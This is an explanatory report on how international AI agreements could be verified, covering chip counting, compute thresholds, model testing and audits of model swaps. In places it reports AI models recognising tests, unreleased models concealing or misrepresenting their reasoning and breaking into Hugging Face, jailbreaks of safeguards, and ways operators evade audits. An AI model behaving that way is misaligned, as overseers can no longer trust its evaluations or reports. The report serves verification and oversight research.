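# Verifying international AI agreements across the supply chain, from chips and data centres to software

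## What would an agreement on AI need to check, and where?

Verification means checking whether a party to an international agreement follows a rule it has accepted. Nuclear inspectors do this when they count missiles or weigh enriched uranium. An agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) might cap the size of the models that companies train, require safety tests before release, or oblige states to disclose their largest projects. No AI agreement with verification was in force in December 2026. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The White House fact sheet provides for an exchange of views and a line for incidents, but not for verification (quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026).

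*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report written largely at the American research organisation RAND, uses two terms from computer security. The Prover is the party trying to show that it complies, and the Verifier is the party checking. A Prover can be a company or a government. A Verifier can be an international body, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), or the other side, as when the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's arsenals. Verification is separate from enforcement, which means punishing breaches. The IAEA, for instance, reports apparent breaches and leaves the response to states, mainly through the UN Security Council.

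A government that suspects its rival of cheating has little reason to hold back, because it would lose ground in a technology with military and economic importance and might be no safer. Baker and colleagues consider an AI system that could escape human control or help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction. If only one state takes care over such systems, it weakens its own industry and still faces much the same danger. The fear of losing ground to a rival has already affected domestic rules. Lobbyists have told the US Congress that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China, while Beijing has retreated from some of its own stricter proposals. Offers of mutual limits also meet suspicion. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials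 naturally see such offers as a trap.

Evidence of compliance would ease some of that suspicion, as long as gathering it did not create a new grievance. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, therefore describes an ideal scheme as one that lets each side see that the other is complying while both keep their most important secrets.

Existing AI rules offer little basis for verifying an international agreement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the approaches of the European Union, the United States and Britain and found that all of them relied on figures companies reported about themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. Self-reporting may be enough when a regulator has authority over the company, but states lack that authority over companies in a rival state.

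### Training, inference and FLOP

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. Computers run the model on a huge stock of text, images or other data, measure its errors, adjust the weights slightly and repeat. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question. Most chips that perform inference can also perform training, according to the *Summary* of verification methods by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a halt to the most advanced AI. A Verifier who finds a hall full of chips therefore still does not know whether they are being used for training or inference.

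Both activities consist of arithmetic on decimal numbers, and one such operation is called a FLOP. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. Many proposals use a compute threshold, an amount of computation or computing capacity above which a rule applies. More computation has tended to produce more capable models, so the total is a rough proxy for capability.

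It is worth working through one example, since the thresholds mean little without it. Take ten thousand H100s, the Nvidia chip that serves as the usual unit of AI computing capacity. Each can perform just under 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40% of that speed. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, which gives:

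10,000 × 0.99 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP a day

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements or their verification, four of which set thresholds. The table lists those thresholds and the one in the EU's AI Act, with the time the ten thousand chips would need to reach each one.

| Total FLOP | Time for 10,000 H100s | Rule that applies, or would apply |
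|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 42 minutes | Monitoring, in the strictest proposal |
| 10^23 | 7 hours | Ban on further training of an existing model, in the strictest proposal |
| 10^24 | 3 days | Ban on training, in the strictest proposal |
| 10^25 | 1 month | Extra duties in the EU; a ban in one proposal and licensing in two |
| 10^26 | Nearly 10 months | Level to which some researchers would raise the EU threshold |
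| 10^27 | 8 years | Ban on training, in two proposals |

Doubling the number of chips halves the time. A hundred thousand H100s would reach 10^27 in under ten months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, estimates that OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, enough to reach 10^27 in about 17 days if it used every chip for one run. It also estimates that chipmakers worldwide had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, so the ten thousand in the example are about one two-thousandth of that total. The strictest proposal would monitor clusters of roughly sixteen H100s or more. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 but only 18 days to reach 10^22.

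These thresholds require very different levels of precision. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to "large-scale" use, which they define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. That is around 10^25 FLOP or more, by the arithmetic above. A ban at 10^24 FLOP, or monitoring from 10^22, would need more precise methods than those they set out to assess.

A count of FLOP also misses some of what drives progress. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) names three main inputs, computation, algorithms and data, and argues that a lasting halt would have to address them all. It cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half had taken fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10^21 FLOP. The ten thousand chips would perform that much computation in about four minutes.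 Better algorithms then let developers reach a given capability with less computation, so a fixed threshold limits capability less over time.

Chips are still the most practical place to start checking. AI chips are specialised, expensive and hard to make, whereas electricity has many other uses, and data and algorithms fit on a disk.

### The supply chain, stage by stage

Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto wafers, thin discs of silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes machines that use it. A Verifier at this stage could record each machine sold and the factory that received it.

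At chip factories, verifiers would check how many wafers are processed and which designs are printed on them. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC of Taiwan handles about 90% of the world's most advanced chip production. Scher notes that manufacturers can see much of their customers' designs, and that independent analysts could check a finished chip's performance by taking it apart.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes as stacks of memory placed next to the processor. Three firms make it (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron), and their delivery records could show who is building AI chips and roughly how many. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory on a common base. TSMC dominates this step as well, and a Verifier there could count the finished chips and register each one before it ships.

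Memory and packaging may be better places to count AI chips than the wafer factory. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, took over 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. A wafer count on its own would mix AI chips with a far larger volume of other products. Packaging happens roughly eight weeks before a chip ships and processor fabrication about sixteen, so a Verifier would also have some warning of new capacity.

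Manufacturers next mount the chips in servers, where inspectors could count them and look for signs of tampering. Data centres house, power and cool the servers. Satellites can spot large data centres, and electricity meters give a coarse measure of their activity. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

Up to this point, a Verifier is counting objects. Further up the chain, it has to find out what those objects are doing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that an inspector in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

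System software, the operating system and the low-level code that starts a chip, is the first such layer. A chip with suitable security features could issue an attestation, a signed report of its identity and the software it has loaded. Workloads, the individual jobs such as a training run or a chatbot service, run on top of that software. Cloud companies' billing records already show how many chips a customer used and for how long, and a Verifier could learn more from activity logs, traffic between machines or rerunning part of a job. Ansari reports that software trained to recognise AI training from signals such as power and network use was 95% accurate. An agreement between rivals would need to detect jobs that an operator disguises, but nobody has systematically tested how well the software does this.

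A training workload produces a model, which a Verifier could test for dangerous capabilities if it had protected access to the weights. The last stage is the application, the product the public uses through a website or app. Any outsider can send it questions and study the answers.

### Four claims to verify

Baker and colleagues organise all this evidence around declarations. Organisations that own or use large-scale computing would report, in confidence, which clusters they have and what they have run on them, including the model weights, the training and usage data and the code. The Verifier would then need to establish four claims, which the report calls subgoals:

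1. The declared models and outputs were produced as claimed.
2. Those models, and the data and code behind them, have the properties that the rules require.
3. Known data centres have no large-scale uses that their owners left out.
4. Nobody has hidden a large amount of computing capacity, whether in one secret data centre or across many small sites.

If all four claims hold, every large-scale use of AI chips complies with the agreement, because the claims cover every way such a use could violate it. Any large-scale use is either declared or undeclared. A declared use can violate the agreement because the declaration is false, or because it is true but describes something forbidden. An undeclared use must take place either in a data centre that the Verifier knows about or somewhere else.

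Suppose that a rule forbids training runs above 10^25 FLOP unless the model passes a safety test, and that a state has declared a data centre with ten thousand H100s. The state could break the rule in several ways. It could report that the chips spent a month running a chatbot when they were training a model. It could declare the training run accurately but skip the safety test. It could declare a real chatbot service that uses only 60% of the chips and secretly train on the rest, which would pass 10^25 FLOP in about ten weeks. Or it could follow the rule at the declared site and train the model at a second, undeclared one.

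A single technique rarely covers all of these. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which adopts the same subgoals, proposes that the Verifier keep a timestamped fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The Prover would later show that its declared workloads match that fingerprint. This could expose a false or incomplete account of that site, but it would not show whether a declared model had passed its safety test or help with undiscovered data centres.

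A verification regime is therefore about as strong as its weakest subgoal, because a Prover that wants to cheat needs only one route and will take the one where it is least likely to be caught. Suppose the Verifier would detect a false declaration with 95% probability, a forbidden property with 90%, an unreported use with 90% and a hidden data centre with 20%. A Prover that chooses the best route then has about a 20% chance of being caught, and raising the first figure to 99% would not change that. A second, independent way of finding hidden data centres, also with a 20% chance of success, would raise the total to 36%. Redundancy within each subgoal therefore helps, and Baker and colleagues pursue it through six layers of verification, ranging from chip security features to national intelligence.

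The rule is an approximation, and Baker and colleagues give two caveats. First, a Prover might accept a higher chance of detection to save money and time, since building a secret data centre takes far more of both than misreporting the use of an existing one. Second, a Prover might spread a violation over several routes and keep each part small enough to escape notice. To address the second problem, Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, with a lower detection threshold for each subgoal than for the agreement as a whole. If a violation of 10^25 FLOP could be split four ways, at least one part would have to reach 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so a Verifier able to detect that much on every route would catch it. The ten thousand H100s would perform that much computation in about a week, compared with a month for the full violation. Lower thresholds are harder to enforce, because many verification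 methods rely on sampling and estimates, and small violations are harder to tell from noise.

The weakest subgoal depends on the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten, who divide the problem slightly differently, conclude that the search for hidden capacity fails first as thresholds fall, because a small facility looks like any other building, while known chips can still be inspected one by one. A Verifier that cannot find hidden sites can monitor only the computing that states choose to show. Koopmanschap and Barten do not advise researchers to concentrate on that search, however, because progress may be easier on the other parts.

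## Why is it not enough to test the finished models and applications?

An AI system is easiest to check where the public uses it. A tester needs only an account and a set of questions, not a special chip or a visit to a data centre. The answers bear directly on governments' concerns: whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon, break into computers or speed up AI research, and whether its safeguards hold when users try to get around them. For instance, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 remained well below the company's own researchers and engineers at automating AI research. METR, an independent evaluator, also tested the model, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's.

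Tests of this kind also pick up capabilities that a compute threshold would miss, because they measure what the model can do in use, however the developer achieved it. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), the training computation needed to reach a given level on the most demanding benchmarks falls by roughly a factor of three each year. Users can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answered in a single pass might need only 10^24 if it could use more computation on each answer.

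Baker and colleagues give three reasons why checking public products would not be enough. Such checks miss models that are never made public, a dishonest party might recognise a test and answer it differently, and inspectors cannot tell from a model's behaviour how its developer trained it.

### Models that outsiders never see

AI companies use their strongest models themselves, sometimes for months before release and sometimes with no release planned. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and other work and that it did not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Axios, 2026). Three months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more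 powerful than their public ones. It also reported that some insiders wanted to keep future models inside the companies for good.

Those sources are anonymous, but some of the unreleased models' work is public. One produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and others broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A safety test at release would have come too late to prevent that break-in.

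Outsiders may not even know that there is something to test. They learned of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in March 2026 because a misconfigured publishing system had exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). Anthropic later said that its staff had used Mythos widely during the later stages of its development, as Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

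*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that companies might have strong strategic and economic reasons never to release their most advanced systems and instead to use them internally, above all to automate research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that this internal use shapes later public models, because a company that speeds up its research with a private model decides how soon its next products arrive and what they can do. An agreement meant to slow the growth of capabilities could therefore fail even if every public product passed its tests.

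Governments have further reasons for secrecy. Baker and colleagues mention large disinformation operations, cyberattacks and unsafe research, none of which needs a public website.

### Swapped models and recognised tests

An evaluator who questions a model through a website or programming interface does not see the weights, so the operator could be answering with a different model. Many ordinary customers already face this problem because they buy access to leading models through resellers, who can save money by passing requests to a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked 24 model offerings from three unofficial resellers against fingerprints of the official models, which are characteristic patterns in their answers. Eleven failed and another three deviated substantially. On one set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through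 the official service and about 37% through the resellers. A failed check does not prove that the reseller swapped the model, and a pass covers only the period of the test, since the reseller can change models afterwards.

Crude swaps are cheap to detect. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, exploit the fact that models asked to choose a number, letter or colour at random have favourites. Their audit puts five such questions to the suspect service, 50 times each, and compares the spread of answers with a stored record from the official service. For each question it calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if both services behaved identically. It then combines the five:

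T = (1/5) × Σ tan[π(½ − p)]

A p-value near ½ adds almost nothing to this sum, while a very small one adds a lot. Suppose the operator recognises four of the questions and passes them to the genuine model, so that each has a p-value of ½, while the fifth has a p-value of 0.0001. T is then about 637, which corresponds to an overall p-value of 0.0005, far below the usual cut-off of 0.05. One unrecognised question is therefore enough to expose the swap, though an operator who recognised all five would pass. In trials with 16 models, the audit gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time for each of the four models that Miao and colleagues studied most closely, and it cost less than five US cents.

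A determined operator can evade detection in subtler ways. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them against the detection methods then available. In one, the operator serves a compressed copy of the promised model, with the weights stored at lower precision. Software that identifies models by their writing style was about 98% accurate at telling unrelated models apart, but only about half its answers were right when it had to tell the compressed copy from the original. In another, the operator mixes genuine answers with substitutes. When a fifth of the answers came from a compressed copy, a statistical comparison of large batches of text did no better than chance. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method could reliably catch a determined operator. The most robust remedy they found was to run the model in a protected part of the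 chip that attests to what it has loaded, which reduced output by less than 3% when the service was busy.

False alarms matter as well, particularly between rivals. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit that flagged 78% of swaps to a different model. When the operator kept the same model, the audit flagged only 8% of slight changes to the randomness of its answers, but 61% of changes to how much it reasoned before answering. A Verifier that treated every flag as a violation would accuse honest operators fairly often.

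These methods are also harder to apply to an agreement between states. They generally compare the suspect service with a trusted copy of the promised model. A customer can get that copy from the official seller, but a Verifier checking a rival's model would have to get it from the state under inspection.

Even with an honest operator, the model may behave differently when it is under test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the four open-source models rated the test as more test-like 78% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found a signal in each that separated test prompts from ordinary ones.

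A model can recognise a test without behaving better during it, so these scores do not measure how far test results mislead. They do make good results harder to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites an outside evaluator who declined to judge whether one leading model was misaligned, meaning inclined to pursue aims its developers did not intend. The model's output mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. Evaluators might once have settled the matter by reading a model's written reasoning, but Mills's sources reported that the most advanced internal models sometimes concealed their reasoning or produced a misleading version of it.

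### What behaviour leaves out about training

Many proposed rules, such as a cap on the FLOP used in a training run, concern how a developer makes a model. Test scores are a poor guide to whether the developer followed them. If training becomes three times more efficient each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 10^25 in two years. If the cap lies between those figures, an evaluator who sees only the capability cannot tell whether the developer exceeded it or used better algorithms.

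Baker and colleagues give another example, in which a model readily helps with dangerous requests. The developer may have built safeguards that do not work, or someone may have removed working safeguards through further training. A government would respond very differently to an engineering failure than to deliberate removal, but the model's answers could be the same in both cases.

### A state with 100,000 chips

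Suppose a state owns 100,000 H100s. It has agreed not to train any model with more than 10^26 FLOP and to submit every model in large-scale use for a safety test. It submits one model, which passes, and runs a public chatbot on 10,000 of the chips.

The tested model did not show the dangerous capabilities that the evaluators looked for, and its safeguards withstood the attacks they tried. If the public service really uses that model, the service is probably less dangerous than one that uses an untested model.

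However, the evaluators do not know whether the 10,000 chips are still running the tested model, whether every user gets that model, or how much computation went into training it. Above all, they know nothing about the other 90,000 chips. At the rate used earlier (3.4 × 10^23 FLOP a day for 10,000 chips), those chips can perform about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP a day and would pass the cap of 10^26 FLOP in about 33 days. They could instead be running an untested model for the state's own hackers, and neither use would change the chatbot's answers.

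The test mainly provides evidence for the second of the four claims that a Verifier needs to establish, that a declared model has the required properties. It weakly supports the first, that the state has described its models and their outputs truthfully, and does not support the claims about unreported use and hidden chips. Asking the chatbot better questions would not help with those two, because the 90,000 chips are not connected to it.

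### Evaluators inside the laboratory

One reply is that companies can give evaluators access to their internal systems. Charnock and colleagues describe a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given government testers in Britain and the United States non-public versions of their safeguards. The testers found several ways around them, including "universal jailbreaks", which defeat safeguards across many kinds of request. The companies used the results to repair the safeguards.

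Charnock and colleagues propose that companies also report regularly on how much of their internal computation goes to internal models, how long these models work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Companies would also publish benchmark scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. The more sensitive details would go only to regulators or trusted outside reviewers. California and the EU already require some reporting on internal use, though neither specifies in detail what companies must disclose.

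This kind of access would close much of the first gap, because evaluators could test unreleased models that the company acknowledges. If evaluators could load the weights themselves, it would also be harder for the company to swap models during the test. Training records and conversations with staff would give evaluators some evidence of how the company made the model, which they could not get through any interface.

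It would help less with a model that recognises tests, because the model could recognise tests run on site too. The evaluators would also still depend on what their hosts chose to show them. In the example, the state might reveal a second model in training on 50,000 chips, but the evaluators would have to take its word about the remaining 40,000. The cases that Charnock and colleagues describe involved companies that had agreed to the testing and could use the results. A government running a secret programme would have strong reasons to keep evaluators away from it.

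### Checks on a model in use

Companies that run models for customers also keep records, which a Verifier might use between tests. Ansari's *Beyond Training* classifies 20 mechanisms that work while a model is in use, six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. Some measure how much text each request uses, identify the customer or record the region that handled the request. Others filter answers, limit the number of requests or shut a service down. Ansari examined documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that 15 of the 20 rely on technology already in commercial use.

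That figure shows what is available but gives little indication of how well it would resist an opponent, so Ansari rated each mechanism again against opponents with different roles and resources. The table shows how many of the 20 were adequate against users of a service and against the organisation operating it.

| Opponent | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability, such as a state |
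|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Operator | 9 | 2 | 0 |

International verification mostly concerns the bottom right-hand corner, where the state runs the model or controls the company that does. Ansari rated 17 mechanisms inadequate there and three partly effective: attestation from protected hardware, cryptographic signatures on a model's calls to other software, and limits on request rates. Most of the 17 depend on an honest platform, and a state can run the model on its own machines. The ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second rater who assessed the commercial readiness of seven mechanisms agreed on five and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two.

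Several providers offer evaluation tools that record which model a customer tested and how it scored, but none signs the results cryptographically, so a reader has to trust that the report is complete and names the right model. Location records show where a request entered the provider's system, but not which chips processed it. Ansari concludes that monitoring where inference takes place, confining it to one country and certifying individual answers would all depend on evidence from the hardware. Models with publicly available weights are even harder to verify, because anyone with suitable chips can run them without a provider.

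### What hardware evidence cannot show

Evidence from chips, by contrast, can show how much computation a state has used, but not what the resulting models can do. If inspectors accounted for all 100,000 chips in the example and showed that the state had completed one new training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, they would know that it had respected the cap, but not whether the new model could help someone design a pathogen. The cap would also limit capabilities less as algorithms improved. After four years of threefold annual gains, a run of that size would produce a model that had once taken about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, 40 times the cap.

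Baker and colleagues make the same point about technical rules in general. Even if a Verifier proves that a training run stayed below a certain size, or that a model stayed below a certain score on a test, governments would still need to analyse separately whether the rule reduces the danger they care about.

Testing models would be more useful if combined with evidence from hardware. MIRI suggests that protected hardware could confirm that the code and weights in a test match those in training or deployment, which might expose an attempt to submit a weaker model for testing. There are proposals for doing this without revealing the weights.

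MIRI judges that AI capabilities in 2026 are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to measure them. Developers have also had to revise their own conclusions. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing a series of recent cybersecurity incidents.

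## Can AI chips be counted from the factory to the data centre?

To account for a state's computing capacity, a Verifier first has to know how many AI chips the state has. Chips are easiest to count when they are new, because nearly all of them come from a few suppliers, mainly TSMC. They then pass to server makers, distributors, cloud companies and resellers in many countries, and each sale makes them harder to count.

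Koopmanschap and Barten consider tracking new chips technically feasible today. Verifiers would follow each chip from fabrication to installation, and states would normally refuse transfers to unmonitored sites. Any factory that verifiers could not track would stop production. If tracking failed, states could halt all production by closing a handful of plants. However, Koopmanschap and Barten leave aside legal and commercial obstacles, and closing TSMC's packaging lines would be an extreme response to losing track of chips.

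They also judge that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because such plants are too large and complex. For known factories, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists controls on lithography machines and silicon wafers, inspections to check that production caps are met, and satellite images and electricity readings to confirm that a closed plant stays closed.

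### How much China makes for itself

A count at TSMC would miss chips from Chinese factories. Export controls keep ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China, so a register of those machines would not reveal Chinese capacity either. A Verifier would also have to track older lithography machines or inspect the Chinese factories.

Chinese output of AI chips was still small by world standards in the latest figures. Voronoi's *Ranked*, which compares five chip designers, reports that Huawei shipped the equivalent of 132,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2025, about 3% of the five companies' total, while Nvidia shipped the equivalent of 2.96 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimated in October 2026 that about 10% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 had ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips, and 72% in the United States. In November it estimated that Huawei's data centre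 at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Even a small share can matter to an agreement, because at the rate used earlier, 132,000 H100s would perform 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks. Ansari also warns that the period in which a few companies control chip production is coming to an end, while some proposed verification hardware would take five and a half to eight years to develop and deploy widely. Counting chips needs no new hardware, so it could start sooner.

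### From the wafer to the scrapyard

For each step in a chip's life, the table gives evidence that a Verifier could use and a way the chip could drop out of the count.

| Step | Evidence | How the count could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Wafer counts for each design, with inspectors or cameras in the factory | An unreported production run |
| Testing | Numbers of processors that pass and fail | A working processor listed as a reject |
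| Packaging | Processors and memory delivered, finished chips shipped; the chip enters a registry | Output from an unmonitored packaging line |
| Board and server assembly | A record matching each chip to a server | Chips moved between servers |
| Shipment | Export and import declarations, delivery receipts | A false destination or buyer |
| Installation | An inspector's check of chip identifiers on site | False labels |
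| Resale | Matching reports from seller and buyer | A private sale that neither reports |
| Scrapping | Destruction in front of an inspector | A working chip reported as scrap |

Several proposals would send inspectors to chip factories. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) suggests inspections to establish how many chips a plant makes and of what kind, followed by checks of chip identifiers at data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) adds interviews with employees, inventory audits and chain-of-custody records, in which each firm documents every transfer and period of storage. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sketches a scheme modelled on arms control. Factories would report their stocks of AI chips and chipmaking machines, and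 inspectors might watch the exits continuously to compare what left the plant with what it had reported.

A single record, such as a factory's test results, is rarely enough to verify a chip count. Suppose a factory processes 1,000 wafers, each with 60 processors, and reports that 70% of the processors passed their tests. It should have 42,000 working processors. If 72% really passed, it has another 1,200 that it recorded as rejects. Pass rates vary as a factory improves its process, so a Verifier could not detect the missing processors from the reported pass rate alone.

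The later steps make this kind of cheating harder. Each H100 needs five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so finishing those 1,200 processors would also require 6,000 stacks and time on a packaging line. A Verifier with records from the memory makers and packaging plants could check them for the same discrepancy. It could also ask the factory to keep its rejects until an inspector could watch them being destroyed.

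Chipmakers have their own reasons to keep such records, which help them catch counterfeits and tampering. The industry association SEMI describes a form of traceability that cryptographically links each manufacturing step to the next and makes alterations detectable. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026) reports that Prabhu Jayanna of the chip designer AMD argued at an industry event for evidence of a device's origin, its construction and any changes later in its life. A Verifier might be able to build on these systems, but companies designed them to protect customers and would not want to give a rival state their full production records.

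### Chips that are not what they seem

Even a complete registry can mislead, because an inspector counting serial numbers would not notice if some of the chips differed from the approved design. Someone could alter a circuit during design or manufacture so that a chip did more than its specification allowed, or so that its security features produced false reports.

In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a survey from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) map the points between design and finished chip where an attacker could do the most damage, then assess the available defences. They find that no single technique gives enough protection and recommend several overlapping ones, with the strictest checks reserved for the chips and production steps where a successful attack would have the worst consequences. Under an AI agreement, the processor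 and its security circuits would presumably take priority over simpler parts of the server.

To address the industry's secrecy, Ilhan and colleagues also propose checks by neutral third parties and ways to share data privately. A neutral body might, for instance, confirm that a factory's output of finished chips matches the wafers it used, without telling either government who the customers were. Today a buyer largely has to trust the manufacturer, and the broader aim is to produce evidence that rival states could both accept.

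### Balancing the books

With records from each step, a Verifier can use stock accounting, the method by which a warehouse checks for theft. For any state over any period:

opening stock + production + imports − exports − scrap = chips found

Suppose a state starts the year with 2,000,000 chips, makes none, imports 600,000, exports 50,000 and scraps 30,000. Inspectors should find 2,520,000. If they find only 2,495,000, then 25,000 are missing, or about 1%. They may be in a secret data centre, but they may also be in a customs warehouse, or a clerk may have entered a shipment twice.

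Small counting errors matter because there are so many chips. An error of 1% on 20 million chips is 200,000 chips. If those were H100s, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 15 days and 10^27 in under five months. A Verifier that accounted for 99% of the world's chips could still have missed enough chips to break even the loosest of the proposed bans.

Chips have an advantage over nuclear material, which inspectors often have to weigh or sample, because chips come in whole units and each can carry an identifier. A registry that lists chips individually would show which chip was missing and who last reported having it, while comparing totals would show only how many were missing.

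Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose an owner declares 100,000 chips at a site but 1,000 of them are elsewhere. If inspectors choose 300 entries from the registry at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that all 300 are present is about 0.99^300, or 5%, so they would have a 95% chance of discovering the shortfall. This works only if the owner cannot pass off one chip as another. In written testimony to a US House committee in 2025, the technology analyst Gregory Allen cited reports that smugglers had defeated inspections by falsifying serial-number labels. Electronic checks of a chip's identity and location would be harder to fake than a label.

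The count would have gaps even if every owner were honest, because chips spend time in transit and in storage. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the American cloud company CoreWeave had yet to install about 79,000 of the roughly 520,000 processors it had bought. Nvidia held inventory worth $21 billion. A registry would need to record chips in transit and in storage and set deadlines for reporting their arrival, or inspectors would spend much of their time investigating late deliveries.

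### What outsiders can already trace

Epoch AI has tried to draw up such an account from public information. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, which comes to about 14.3 million chips. The rest of the traced chips belong to CoreWeave, with 850,000, and the AI developer xAI, with 550,000.

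Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but the sum is correct only if they are H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is different. An inspector has to distinguish between the two. For example, in the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the processors it makes for Google, which together have the computing capacity of 2 million H100s.

Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to Chinese owners as a group and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A Verifier with a full list of owners would still not know where the chips were. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not track location, and it lists chips under the cloud company that owns them rather than the developer that rents them.

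The total is also out of date. The New York Times still put it at about 20 million in July 2026, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the five designers in Voronoi's ranking shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If sales followed that trend, the industry shipped about 22 million more in the first nine months of 2026. The world total would then have passed 40 million, and a 1% error would be more than 400,000 H100-equivalents.

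Older chips are also hard to count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* begins in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers, so it undercounts the chips in use by leaving out everything sold earlier. It also does not subtract chips that owners have retired, which inflates the count. Nobody knows whether these errors cancel out. For most of Epoch AI's sales estimates, the top of the range is also about twice the bottom.

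Missing sales records from earlier years matter little if an agreement covers only large clusters, because sales have grown so fast that chips sold in the last two years account for most of the world's capacity. The gaps matter more under a stricter agreement. For example, a proposal to monitor clusters of sixteen H100s would have to consider a few dozen older processors at a university, whose sale may have left no record beyond an old invoice.

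In stock accounting, chips that already exist at the first declaration belong to the opening stock, and a mistake there carries forward into every later year. A state that wanted a secret reserve could leave 100,000 existing chips out of that declaration, report every new chip honestly, and still have accounts that balance. Manufacturers' records might expose the omission of recent chips, but the Verifier would have to physically search for older ones.

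### What smuggling says about present controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the scale of smuggling gives some idea of how well existing records track chips after a sale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

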